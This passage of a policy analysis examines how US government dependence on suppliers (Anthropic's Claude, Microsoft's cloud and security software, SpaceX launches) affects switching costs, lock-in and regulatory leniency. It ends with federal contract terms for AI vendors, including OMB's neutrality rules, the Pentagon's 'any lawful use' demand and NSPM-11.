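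Agencies went back to Claude afterwards. Anthropic says weekly active users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and late October. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and the starting number may have been small. If the figure is roughly right, it suggests that many employees preferred Claude, since they had cheap alternatives and had just had to manage without it.

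The military, which used Claude inside Palantir's Maven system, found it harder to stop using it. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase the model out. Tillipman notes that the military reportedly continued to use Claude in operations in Iran after the order. The phase-out period allowed this, but the continued use suggests that the Pentagon could not easily do without the model in the middle of a campaign.

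In September, Emil Michael estimated that the move was about 90% complete, so it took longer than six months, although the court's intervention had made the original deadline less important. If he is right, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for months rather than years.

The Pentagon depended on Claude because it had no alternative already on its classified systems, not because of a promotional price. It had to bring in competitors' models before it could move the work. Civilian agencies already had several models to choose from and could switch Claude off almost at once.

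## What does lock-in to cloud and office software show?

The AI vendors' first renewals came too soon to show whether federal agencies can leave those vendors cheaply. Microsoft made the same agencies a similar offer in 2021, a free trial that ended years ago. What happened afterwards also bears on whether officials treat a supplier more leniently once agencies can't do without its products.

### The free security upgrade

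In late 2020 the US government discovered that Russian hackers had been inside its networks for much of the year. They got in through software from SolarWinds, then exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from several agencies. Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 licence, which lacked security tools that might have alerted them. Those tools came with the G5 licence, which retails for nearly 60% more.

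In November 2024 ProPublica reported what Microsoft did next, drawing partly on interviews with eight former employees. The Biden administration wanted the company to add the tools to the licences agencies already had. Microsoft refused to give them away permanently, but offered the G5 features free for up to a year and pledged $150 million in technical services. Few agencies had taken up an earlier free trial of a single auditing tool, so this time Microsoft sent consultants into the agencies to install the products and train staff.

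According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 when it renewed in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. The Pentagon had resisted the upgrade for years because of the cost.

The customers may have just liked the product. The Pentagon says it tested several vendors' tools, though it would not name them, and its chief information officer at the time said "we knew it worked". Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, points out that the SolarWinds hack had also given agencies a new reason to pay for security. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name, Karan Sondhi, now works for a competitor.

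The loss of alternatives is better evidence of lock-in. Microsoft's salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products that the G5 made redundant, a strategy they called "take-out". An agency that followed this advice no longer had those products when the trial ended, so it had to either pay for the G5 or buy and install new tools.

Microsoft did all this without competing for a contract. It supplied the consultants under agreements for free services and treated the software as a 100% discount on contracts it already held. GSA later added the $1 Claude offer to an existing contract too.

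Lawyers who spoke to ProPublica objected to Microsoft's offer on several grounds. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the free software could break the rule against gifts from contractors, but he knew of no case that had applied the rule that way. Christopher Sagers, an antitrust professor, thought Microsoft might have engaged in "exclusionary conduct" by making its product hard to remove before rivals had a chance to bid. Eve Lyon, a government procurement specialist for four decades, suggested that parts of the offer might be technically legal but still wrong.

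Microsoft replied that it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems and that agencies were free to buy elsewhere. It also said at first that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust concerns. Tim Wu, then President Biden's adviser on competition, said there had been only a short phone call, in which he told the company that the White House had no power to approve anything. Microsoft then withdrew its statement and called the conversation informal. The Federal Trade Commission later investigated the company's bundling, according to Android Authority, so being an important supplier did not protect Microsoft from all regulatory scrutiny.

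### Why leaving is expensive

Cloud providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their systems. An agency that runs connected systems on two clouds may pay these fees every time data crosses between them, rather than once, as it would if it left for good. The fees therefore discourage an agency from trying a second provider, even if it has no plans to leave its main one.

Identity systems are harder to replace. Microsoft's Active Directory and Entra hold each employee's account and control what that person can open. An agency that leaves has to re-create those accounts and permissions elsewhere and reconnect every application that relied on them. A mistake could lock staff out or expose files to the wrong people.

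Bundling makes rival products look expensive. Suppose a rival's security tool costs $50 per user per year and an agency considers it worth $30 more than Microsoft's. If both tools cost $50, the agency would choose the rival's. But once it has paid for the G5 bundle, Microsoft's tool costs nothing extra, so buying the rival's would mean spending $50 to gain $30 of value.

Microsoft can also make its software more expensive on other companies' clouds. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers did. In those cases, Amazon could match Microsoft's price only by taking a loss on the software. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that these practices were reducing competition. Microsoft said the regulator "misses the mark again" and had overlooked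 Google's rapid growth, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Must Face Tougher UK Antitrust Probe, CMA Says*.

Agencies can also become locked in without restrictive contract terms. Some US officials told GAO that they had configured their software so specifically for one cloud provider that moving would cost too much, although nothing in the contract stopped them.

### What the measurements show

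GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) found that five of the six federal agencies it examined had encountered restrictive licences. Three had to buy licences again to use software in the cloud that they already used on their own machines. Two faced extra fees for running a vendor's software on another company's cloud. One had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its data.

Officials at the six agencies told GAO that they had met few such restrictions and that the effects had not been significant. They may be right, but no agency could give GAO a figure for the extra cost. None of the six had full guidance on managing the problem, and GAO had found a similar lack of guidance at the Pentagon in 2023. Six agencies are too few to represent the whole government.

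Across the whole UK cloud market, the CMA found that less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Many customers told the regulator that the costs of moving outweighed the benefits, which suggests that the low rate does not simply reflect satisfaction. Microsoft and Amazon each supplied 30% to 40% of basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, while Google, in third place, supplied 5% to 10%. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

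The investigation found that cloud credits, which providers give customers to spend on their services, weren't harming competition at the time, though they could if they grew. A free offer is more worrying when it comes with the other barriers, as Microsoft's did in 2021.

The inquiry recommended that the regulator consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules on how they treat customers and rivals. In March 2026, the regulator's board decided not to open investigations into giving them that status. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* described the decision as a surprise. The regulator relied on voluntary changes instead. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) announced changes to moving data out, switching and interoperability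 for UK customers of Azure, its cloud.

By October both companies had removed transfer fees for customers who switch, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA still wanted them to do more, and on 19 November it began gathering evidence about identity and access management, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Removing the fees may not raise the switching rate much, because rebuilding a permissions system is much harder than removing a fee.

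Britain has been tougher on Microsoft's office software, showing that a state can seek new powers over a supplier it relies on. In October the CMA proposed strategic market status for the company's business software, which more than a million British businesses and public bodies use. The CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the legal deadline for a decision.

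### Did dependence weaken oversight?

The prospect of a federal contract may have given Microsoft a reason to keep quiet about a security flaw. One of its engineers had warned for years about the weakness the Russian hackers later exploited. ProPublica reported that product leaders dismissed him partly because they feared that admitting the problem would hurt the company's chances of winning a large government cloud deal. Microsoft says it reviewed the issue several times and weighs many factors in such decisions.

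In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyberattacks, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and pressed the company to overhaul its security culture. Microsoft promised to put security "above all else".

The breach did not lead the government to rely less on the company. In May 2024 Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt accused the Pentagon of "doubling down on a failed strategy" by becoming more dependent on Microsoft. Faehl said it was wrong to suggest that using Microsoft's products put customers at greater risk. In September 2025 GSA signed a government-wide discount deal with Microsoft covering office, cloud and security products. But an agency can reasonably keep buying from a company that is correcting its faults,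 so the purchases alone don't show that oversight weakened.

FedRAMP's security review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud suite for sensitive data, is stronger evidence. In March 2026 ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department did its own assessment of Microsoft's GCC High and deployed it in early 2020. FedRAMP began a separate review that April and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. Reviewers agreed to start with the email service alone, but they never got the detail they wanted, which they said Amazon and Google routinely provided.

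At first the Chinese breach made FedRAMP stricter. After a call with a White House official, its interim director, Brian Conrad, believed he had support to stand firm. In October 2023 he ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on the product, only about 12 weeks' work for one person.

Two months later, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside Microsoft's representative at a meeting with FedRAMP and criticised the reviewers' work, according to two people who attended. She had approved GCC High for her department and would have been accountable for that decision if hackers had broken in. Pentagon officials also asked about the delay, because defence contractors already used the product and worried about losing their contracts.

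A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team managed to examine only two of the many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. The team had written that refusing authorisation "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H".

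FedRAMP's rules allowed agencies to use the product during the review. In April 2020, a refusal would have affected mainly the Justice Department. By late 2024, it would have affected several agencies, as well as contractors such as Boeing. The longer the review went on, the more disruption a refusal would have caused, whoever was responsible for the delay.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and never received the reviewers' final criticism. Its representative, John Bergin, complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. But when ProPublica read him the reviewers' conclusions, he called them "pretty damning". GSA, which runs FedRAMP, says the programme's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough, but many agencies don't have the staff to judge it well.

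This is close to the evidence needed to support the softer-regulation hypothesis. FedRAMP approved a product it could not properly assess, and its reviewers recorded agencies' existing use of it as a reason. But this is a single case, and dependence was not the only cause. Microsoft also chose and paid the outside firms that assessed its product. A former reviewer said two of those firms privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. Kratos, one of the two, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

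In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to maintain GCC High, although the department barred foreigners from such work without a waiver. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials before 2020 but acknowledged that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers. It has since ended the practice.

Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. It also hired Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had started a campaign against contractors with poor cybersecurity. Microsoft says that both hires complied with ethics rules and that hiring Rogers had no connection to GCC High. The hires are weak evidence of favouritism, since both women joined Microsoft after the authorisation.

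### The Pentagon's multi-vendor remedy

The Pentagon once planned to put much of its computing on a single company's cloud. In 2019 it awarded Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In December 2022 it replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, under which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders.

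A multi-vendor contract makes it easier to place new work with another company, but it does not help an agency move a system that already runs on one provider's cloud. All five agencies that reported restrictive licences to GAO had cloud contracts with several providers, which gave them a possible way around a restriction but did not prevent the extra costs. In 2022 and 2023, the Pentagon was moving the military services to Microsoft's G5 office and security software. It was therefore becoming more dependent on one company for that software while it opened its cloud computing to four companies.

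### What carries over to AI models

Frontier models are easier to swap than a cloud or an office suite. They all take in text and return text, so programmers can often switch an application from one model to another with fairly small changes, though they then need to test it because the same instructions can produce different answers. Egress fees also matter less, since the agency's documents can stay where they are while a new model reads them. Civilian agencies removed Claude quickly, which is consistent with easier switching, although the Pentagon took months.

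An AI assistant is harder to replace once it can search an employee's email or edit files, because it then needs permissions from the identity system and connections to the office software. Microsoft supplies many agencies with both systems. An agency might replace OpenAI's model within weeks but still struggle to leave the office suite in which its staff use AI.

Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) reports the provisional view of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that AI will not erode Microsoft's power in business software within five years. The CMA also plans to examine whether rival AI tools can compete fairly with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Microsoft says Copilot is open and works alongside competing services.

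Bundling carries over to AI almost unchanged. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* (2025) reported that the free year of Copilot in the 2025 GSA deal was for agencies with the G5. Agencies that had begun paying for the G5 after the 2021 trial therefore qualified for a free trial of Microsoft's AI. The deal also discounted Entra ID Governance, an identity product. Some of the deal's discounts last up to 36 months (GSA, 2025), so the full cost may not be clear until 2028 or later.

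The cheap AI deals left agencies with several models to choose from, whereas Microsoft's salespeople had urged customers to drop rival products. Agencies could lose that protection against lock-in if they cut back to one AI vendor to save money. On-site help from the vendor, which OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract allows, could also make a model harder to remove, as it did with Microsoft's G5 software.

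FedRAMP's experience applies to AI even if models are easy to swap, because staff can come to rely on a model before anyone has finished checking it. A reviewer could refuse to approve one model without much disruption if agencies already had others, but refusing would be far harder if every leading model had the same weakness, since agencies would have no approved substitute.

*Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt policy paper by Eyre, recommends that agencies use several cloud providers, ban egress fees in their contracts and require vendors to treat rivals' products as they treat their own. Equal treatment is probably the most valuable of these for AI, because a rival assistant is of little use if it can't reach an agency's email and files. Eyre notes that contracting officers have wide discretion to set such terms when they invite bids. They lose that opportunity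 when an agency accepts a free product as a discount on an existing contract.

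## What does SpaceX show about licensing a supplier the state depends on?

FedRAMP's reviewers struggled to refuse a product that agencies were already using. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a similar problem with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. NASA pays SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and the Pentagon buys launches and satellite communications from it. But SpaceX can't launch without an FAA licence, so one part of the government can ground a company that other parts need. Before granting a licence, the FAA reviews public safety, national security and foreign policy, insurance, and environmental impact, according to its *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*.

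### How much each side needs the other

NASA's dependence on SpaceX is the easiest to see. SpaceX's Dragon capsule restored America's ability to fly astronauts to and from the space station in 2020, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* (2026). The only other American capsule NASA had hired for the job, Boeing's Starliner, had carried a crew just once by mid-2025, and NASA brought it back without them. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia to fly its astronauts.

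The military has more choice. In April 2025 the Space Force divided its most demanding launches for the next five years among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance (ULA, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin) and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025) lists 28 expected missions for SpaceX, 19 for ULA and seven for Blue Origin, which gives SpaceX 52% of the total. The official figure of "about 60%" is higher because it leaves out Blue Origin's missions. SpaceX's share of the expected value is lower, at 43% ($5.9 billion of $13.7 billion).

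The Space Force has relied on SpaceX more heavily than those shares suggest. Space Systems Command, its buying arm, gave SpaceX seven of the first nine missions, and GovCon Wire reported that SpaceX then won five of the next seven. That is 12 of 16, or 75%. Price may be part of the reason. In the first round, SpaceX charged an average of $121 million per mission and ULA charged $214 million, although the missions were not identical.

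SpaceX's competitors were new to military launches or flying new rockets. ULA's Vulcan had won certification only the week before the April awards, and Blue Origin's New Glenn had first reached orbit in January, according to Fortune (2025). The Space Force allows about two years to prepare each mission, so it could not have moved many launches to another company quickly.

SpaceX also depends on the government. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) reports that the US government provided 20.9% of the company's revenue in 2025. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) puts total revenue at about $18.7 billion, so the government paid roughly $3.9 billion. The Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI could have provided at most about 2% of that company's revenue.

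The government's share of SpaceX's revenue was 25.2% in 2023 and has fallen each year since. Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, now brings in more money than anything else it sells. If the government's share keeps falling, the threat of losing federal contracts will matter less to SpaceX, while the Space Force will still need its rockets.

### Fines and groundings

In February 2023 the FAA (2023) proposed fining SpaceX $175,000 for launching the previous August without first submitting data on the risk of a collision in orbit. In September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed another $633,009 in penalties over two launches in 2023. SpaceX had gone ahead with one before the agency approved changes to its communications plan, and had used a new propellant farm without approval for the other.

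These fines are tiny for SpaceX, which took in their $633,009 total about every 18 minutes in 2025. But the FAA said it had followed penalty guidelines set by statute, so the amounts are poor evidence of favouritism. The FAA rarely fined launch companies at all, according to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*.

SpaceX argued that it had told the FAA about the changes in advance and the agency had not stopped it. Musk threatened to sue for "regulatory overreach" (The Star, *FAA seeks to fine SpaceX $633,000 over 2023 launch requirements*, 2024). The company also wrote to the congressional committees that oversee space policy, complaining that the FAA could not keep pace with the industry (*SpaceX blasts proposed FAA fines in complaint letter to Congress*).

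It is unclear what became of the 2024 penalties. Senator Ted Cruz criticised them at the confirmation hearing of Sean Duffy, President Trump's choice to lead the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA. Cruz asked Duffy to commit to reviewing the penalties, and Duffy agreed, according to ProPublica.

Groundings hurt SpaceX far more than fines do. When a flight goes wrong, the FAA can require an investigation and forbid further launches until it is satisfied that the public is safe. It has done this repeatedly with Starship, a rocket SpaceX is still testing. The table lists four of these investigations.

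| Starship flight | FAA closed its review | Time taken | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | September 2023 | About 20 weeks | FAA required dozens of fixes |
| November 2023 | February 2024 | About 14 weeks | FAA required 17 corrective actions |
| January 2025 | March 2025 | About 11 weeks | FAA allowed another flight before closing the review |
| May 2026 | July 2026 | About 7 weeks | FAA cleared Starship to fly again |

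The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX can’t launch another rocket until dozens of fixes are made* (2023) and Fortune (2024) reported the orders that followed the first two flights. The reviews have become shorter, but that doesn't prove the FAA has become more lenient, because the 2026 failure was relatively mild. The booster hit the sea too hard, but nobody reported injuries or damage to public property, and the upper stage completed most of its flight.

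The timing of the 2026 grounding is good evidence that the FAA can still act against SpaceX. The agency announced the grounding on 27 May, a week after SpaceX published the prospectus for its June stock market flotation. In the amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), SpaceX lists delays in obtaining FAA licences among the main risks to its business. The FAA closed the review on 13 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026).

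SpaceX leads these mishap investigations itself. This resembles Microsoft paying the firms that assessed its cloud product, but the FAA has more control. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) quotes the FAA as saying it would take part in every step and approve the final report, including any corrective actions.

### The explosions of early 2025

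The FAA's handling of two Starship explosions over the Caribbean is the best evidence of leniency. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) reconstructed what happened to air traffic in *We're Too Close to the Debris*. After the first explosion, on 16 January 2025, controllers closed airspace for 86 minutes, and at least 21 planes appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone. One plane with 283 passengers was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and flew to an airport through a zone where debris might fall.

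Reuters' *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes* shows that the FAA let Starship fly again in March before closing its review of the January explosion. The March rocket also exploded, and Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* reports that controllers diverted 28 aircraft, put 40 in holding patterns and delayed 171 departures.

The FAA grounded Starship after both explosions, but neither the agency nor Duffy tried to suspend or revoke Starship's licence, which the law permits when public safety requires it. In May 2025 the FAA agreed to let SpaceX fly Starship from Texas up to 25 times a year, rather than five. After a further environmental assessment in November, the FAA found that additional flight paths would have no significant environmental impact, so it did not require the fuller study known as an environmental impact statement.

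In February 2025, FAA leaders convened a panel of experts to reconsider the danger from debris, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by To Vima. The agency later suspended the panel unexpectedly. But it enlarged the hazard areas for later Starship flights, according to FLYING Magazine, and warned airlines about rocket debris in 2026, according to ProPublica. SpaceX called the Journal's account misleading and said it had put no aircraft at risk.

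### The June 2025 threats

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with his companies. Musk responded by threatening to retire SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft, NASA's main way of reaching the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. About a week later he acknowledged that he "went too far", according to Benzinga's *White House Orders Scrutiny Of SpaceX Contracts Even As Trump-Musk Relationship Warms*.

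The administration kept looking for contracts to cut. On 9 June an official at GSA, which announced the $1 AI deals two months later, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Josh Gruenbaum of GSA led the review. Agencies had to list each contract and say whether a competitor could do the work, according to Firstpost's *Trump explored ways to cut contracts with Elon Musk SpaceX after fallout*.

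Four people familiar with the White House's instructions told Reuters that the purpose was to prepare possible retaliation. GDN Online, which carried the story, put SpaceX's federal contracts at about $22 billion. Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* reported that Pentagon officials were also considering a smaller role for the company in Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system.

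In July the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had concluded most of the contracts were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. A few might face further scrutiny, but the government had cancelled none of them, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX*.

The review's result is stronger evidence of dependence than SpaceX's market share. The president had publicly raised the idea of cancellation, and his officials asked every major customer whether it had an alternative. If SpaceX had been easy to replace, the officials would have had good reason to say so. But the accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the president and Musk had begun to reconcile before the review ended, so officials may have lost interest in finding contracts to cut.

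Golden Dome suggests that the government still had leverage over new programmes, since leaving SpaceX out of one would have been much easier than replacing it on missions it was already preparing. Musk's threat would also have been expensive for SpaceX to carry out, because the company earned about a quarter of its revenue from the US government in 2024 and other agencies might have stopped trusting it. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that some foreign governments were already looking for alternatives to SpaceX's satellites because they found Musk unpredictable.

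The reports describe officials looking for ways to punish SpaceX through its contracts rather than its launch licences. Refusing those licences would also have stopped the government's own satellites and astronauts from flying.

### Other explanations for lenient treatment

The FAA appeared to become more lenient with SpaceX in 2025, and the change of president is a more obvious cause than the government's dependence on the company. NASA and the Pentagon already relied heavily on SpaceX in 2023 and 2024, when the FAA was proposing fines and ordering long lists of fixes, so dependence alone can't explain the shift.

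Musk's political role may have mattered. In early 2025 he was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. Duffy said he had spoken to Musk about airspace reform and wanted DOGE to help upgrade the aviation system, so the head of a regulated company was advising the department that regulated it. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) points out that SpaceX has told investors its government business could suffer if relations with the administration soured.

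The administration relaxed the rules further after Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025, which suggests that their friendship was not the main cause of the FAA's leniency. In August Trump signed an executive order to speed up launch approvals and greatly increase the number of American launches by 2030. *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule* (PolicyRisk, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the FAA dropped a proposed rule that would have required companies to remove rocket parts from space within 25 years of launch. The two men had partly reconciled by then, so this evidence is not decisive.

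A general policy of deregulation fits these later changes better. In July 2026 Duffy announced a proposal to waive requirements under 13 laws, most of them environmental, for commercial launch and re-entry licences (FAA, *LIFTOFF*, 2026). Inman, Stimers and Perry describe it in *Cleared for Launch* (2026) as a direct response to the executive order. The FAA accepted comments until the end of August, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) submitted some jointly with four state environmental bodies. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, is also narrowing its reviews, according to Morgan Lewis's *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026).

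SpaceX's competitors benefit from the same policy. By March 2026 Blue Origin, Rocket Lab and ULA had moved older licences to Part 450, a simpler system that lets one licence cover many launches. The FAA created that system during Trump's first term, before Musk had any role in government. But SpaceX gains most from any rule that makes launching easier, because it launches more than anyone else. SpaceX claims in its prospectus to have launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year since 2023.

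SpaceX's safety record justifies lighter regulation of its older rocket, Falcon 9. The company reports a success rate above 99%, so an inspector might reasonably worry less about a late form from SpaceX than about one from a startup on its second launch. But that record gives little reason to be patient with Starship, which has a different design and had just exploded twice.

Kowatek's *It seems the FAA office overseeing SpaceX’s Starship probe* notes that the FAA's commercial space office also has a legal duty to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches. This would incline it towards approval even if the government never bought a launch. The article also gives some evidence that the government's dependence on SpaceX matters, reporting that members of Congress had urged the FAA to approve launches faster, mainly because Starship was central to national strategic goals. NASA plans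 to use a version of Starship to land astronauts on the Moon and hopes to test it in orbit with a crewed spacecraft in 2027, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’*.

That pressure comes from legislators, though. Unlike FedRAMP's reviewers in the Microsoft case, the FAA has not publicly cited the government's needs as a reason for approving a flight. Deregulation probably explains most of the change since 2025, and dependence probably makes the harshest penalties less attractive under any president.

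Starship is also a fairly easy test of the FAA's independence. The government's satellites and astronauts mostly fly on Falcon 9, so grounding Starship delays NASA's future plans but interrupts little that agencies use today. The FAA grounded Falcon 9 in July 2024, after its upper stage failed, but let it fly again about two weeks later. A Falcon 9 problem that took six months to fix would show much more about whether the FAA will keep a rocket grounded when the government needs it.

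### How frontier AI differs

| | Rocket launch | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers to the US government | Three for the most demanding military missions | Four developers with 2025 Pentagon awards; eight companies with classified-network agreements |
| Time to switch | About two years to prepare a military mission | Days or weeks for civilian agencies; months for the Pentagon |
| Permission needed | FAA licence before launch | No federal licence before release |
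| After a failure | FAA can ground the rocket | No general power to withdraw a model |

The government has more choice of suppliers for AI than for rockets, and can switch between them more easily. It could drop Claude from civilian agencies almost at once, but could find no good way to drop SpaceX. If the FAA can still ground SpaceX, dependence on any one AI developer shouldn't stop a determined regulator from acting.

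But an AI regulator would find it harder to intervene than the FAA does. SpaceX has to wait for the FAA's approval, so the agency can stop a launch by doing nothing. An AI developer can release a model without asking for approval, and anyone in government who objects has to find the legal authority to intervene while agencies are already using it. FedRAMP was in that position with Microsoft. It is also harder to agree that an AI model has failed. The FAA has a list of nine events that can trigger an investigation, including debris falling outside the expected area. If a model gives an analyst a subtly wrong answer, the analyst may never notice.

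A licence would not settle how strict the regulator should be. The FAA could have suspended Starship's licence in 2025 but chose not to. The licence did oblige the agency to make a decision before each return to flight, and to make it publicly enough for reporters and legislators to criticise.

### SpaceX as an AI company

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*. The deal gave it Grok, which the Pentagon was already buying. Grok is fairly easy to replace, but SpaceX's launch service is not, so an official who wanted to drop Grok might hesitate to anger the company that launches the country's spy satellites. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but buyers of ChatGPT or Claude don't face this risk.

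The FAA's power to license rockets is unlikely to help the government oversee Grok. Its licence reviews don't cover a chatbot's behaviour, and the law firm Morgan Lewis sees agencies keeping more closely to the interests Congress assigned them.

The merger could also leave fewer rockets for the government. SpaceX wants to put AI computing in orbit and has told investors that it may launch its own equipment ahead of additional government contracts, according to BASENOR's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*, a vendor's blog post that quotes the prospectus. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Musk controls 85% of the votes, so other shareholders could not easily overrule him.

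SpaceX's AI business may also soon make federal money less important to the company. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper initial period. That is $15 billion a year, almost four times what the US government paid SpaceX in 2025. After the first three months, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

The deal also makes the AI market less competitive than it looks from the number of developers. It gives Anthropic access to about 325,000 of SpaceX's AI chips. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would have three months to find replacements. SpaceX, which owns Grok, could therefore leave one of the government's alternatives to Grok short of computing power.

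## What terms has the US government demanded from AI vendors?

Because AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, contracts are one of the few ways federal officials can impose conditions on them. In 2025 those conditions mostly concerned data, vendor lock-in and political bias. In 2026 the government went further and asked vendors to give up their say over how it used their models.

### The 2025 rules

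In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued general rules for buying AI in memorandum M-25-22. The memorandum required agencies to update their buying processes and contract terms, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) cites it as an example of federal policy against vendor lock-in. GSA later referred to the memorandum when defining "American AI Systems", the only kind its first draft clause would have allowed.

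President Trump added a political condition in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". OMB's director, Russ Vought, explained the principles in guidance on 11 December. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and express uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their acquisition policies.

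The guidance relies heavily on what vendors disclose. Agencies must collect enough information to judge whether a model complies, but Vought told them not to require sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). An agency that buys through a reseller may get only the information the developer is willing to share.

OMB called compliance with the truthfulness and neutrality terms "material to contract eligibility and payment". Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) warns that this could expose vendors that fall short to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages from contractors that bill it dishonestly. Neutrality is much harder to test than truthfulness. An agency can test truthfulness with questions that have known answers, but two officials may disagree about whether a summary of an immigration debate is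 partisan.

### "Any lawful use" at the Pentagon

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services. He also told the department to prefer models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

A usage policy can be much stricter than the law. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy phone location data from a broker, but a developer forbids customers to track people in bulk with its model. Analysing the data with the model would breach the developer's ordinary terms, but an "any lawful use" term would allow it.

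The Pentagon's preference for unrestricted models puts pressure on developers before contract negotiations begin. A company may never get to negotiate if the Pentagon marks it down for its usage policy, so every bidder has a reason to relax its rules in advance. Anthropic refused to accept the "all lawful purposes" term, while OpenAI agreed to it in February.

### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a model off

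On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

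This goes beyond Hegseth's memo, which covered what the government was allowed to do. A developer that hosts a model in its own cloud can always turn it off. A contract can make doing so a breach, but only a technical change, such as moving the model to servers the developer can't reach, would prevent it. The mention of contractual clauses suggests that a promise may be enough, so agencies could reasonably disagree about how much they have to change.

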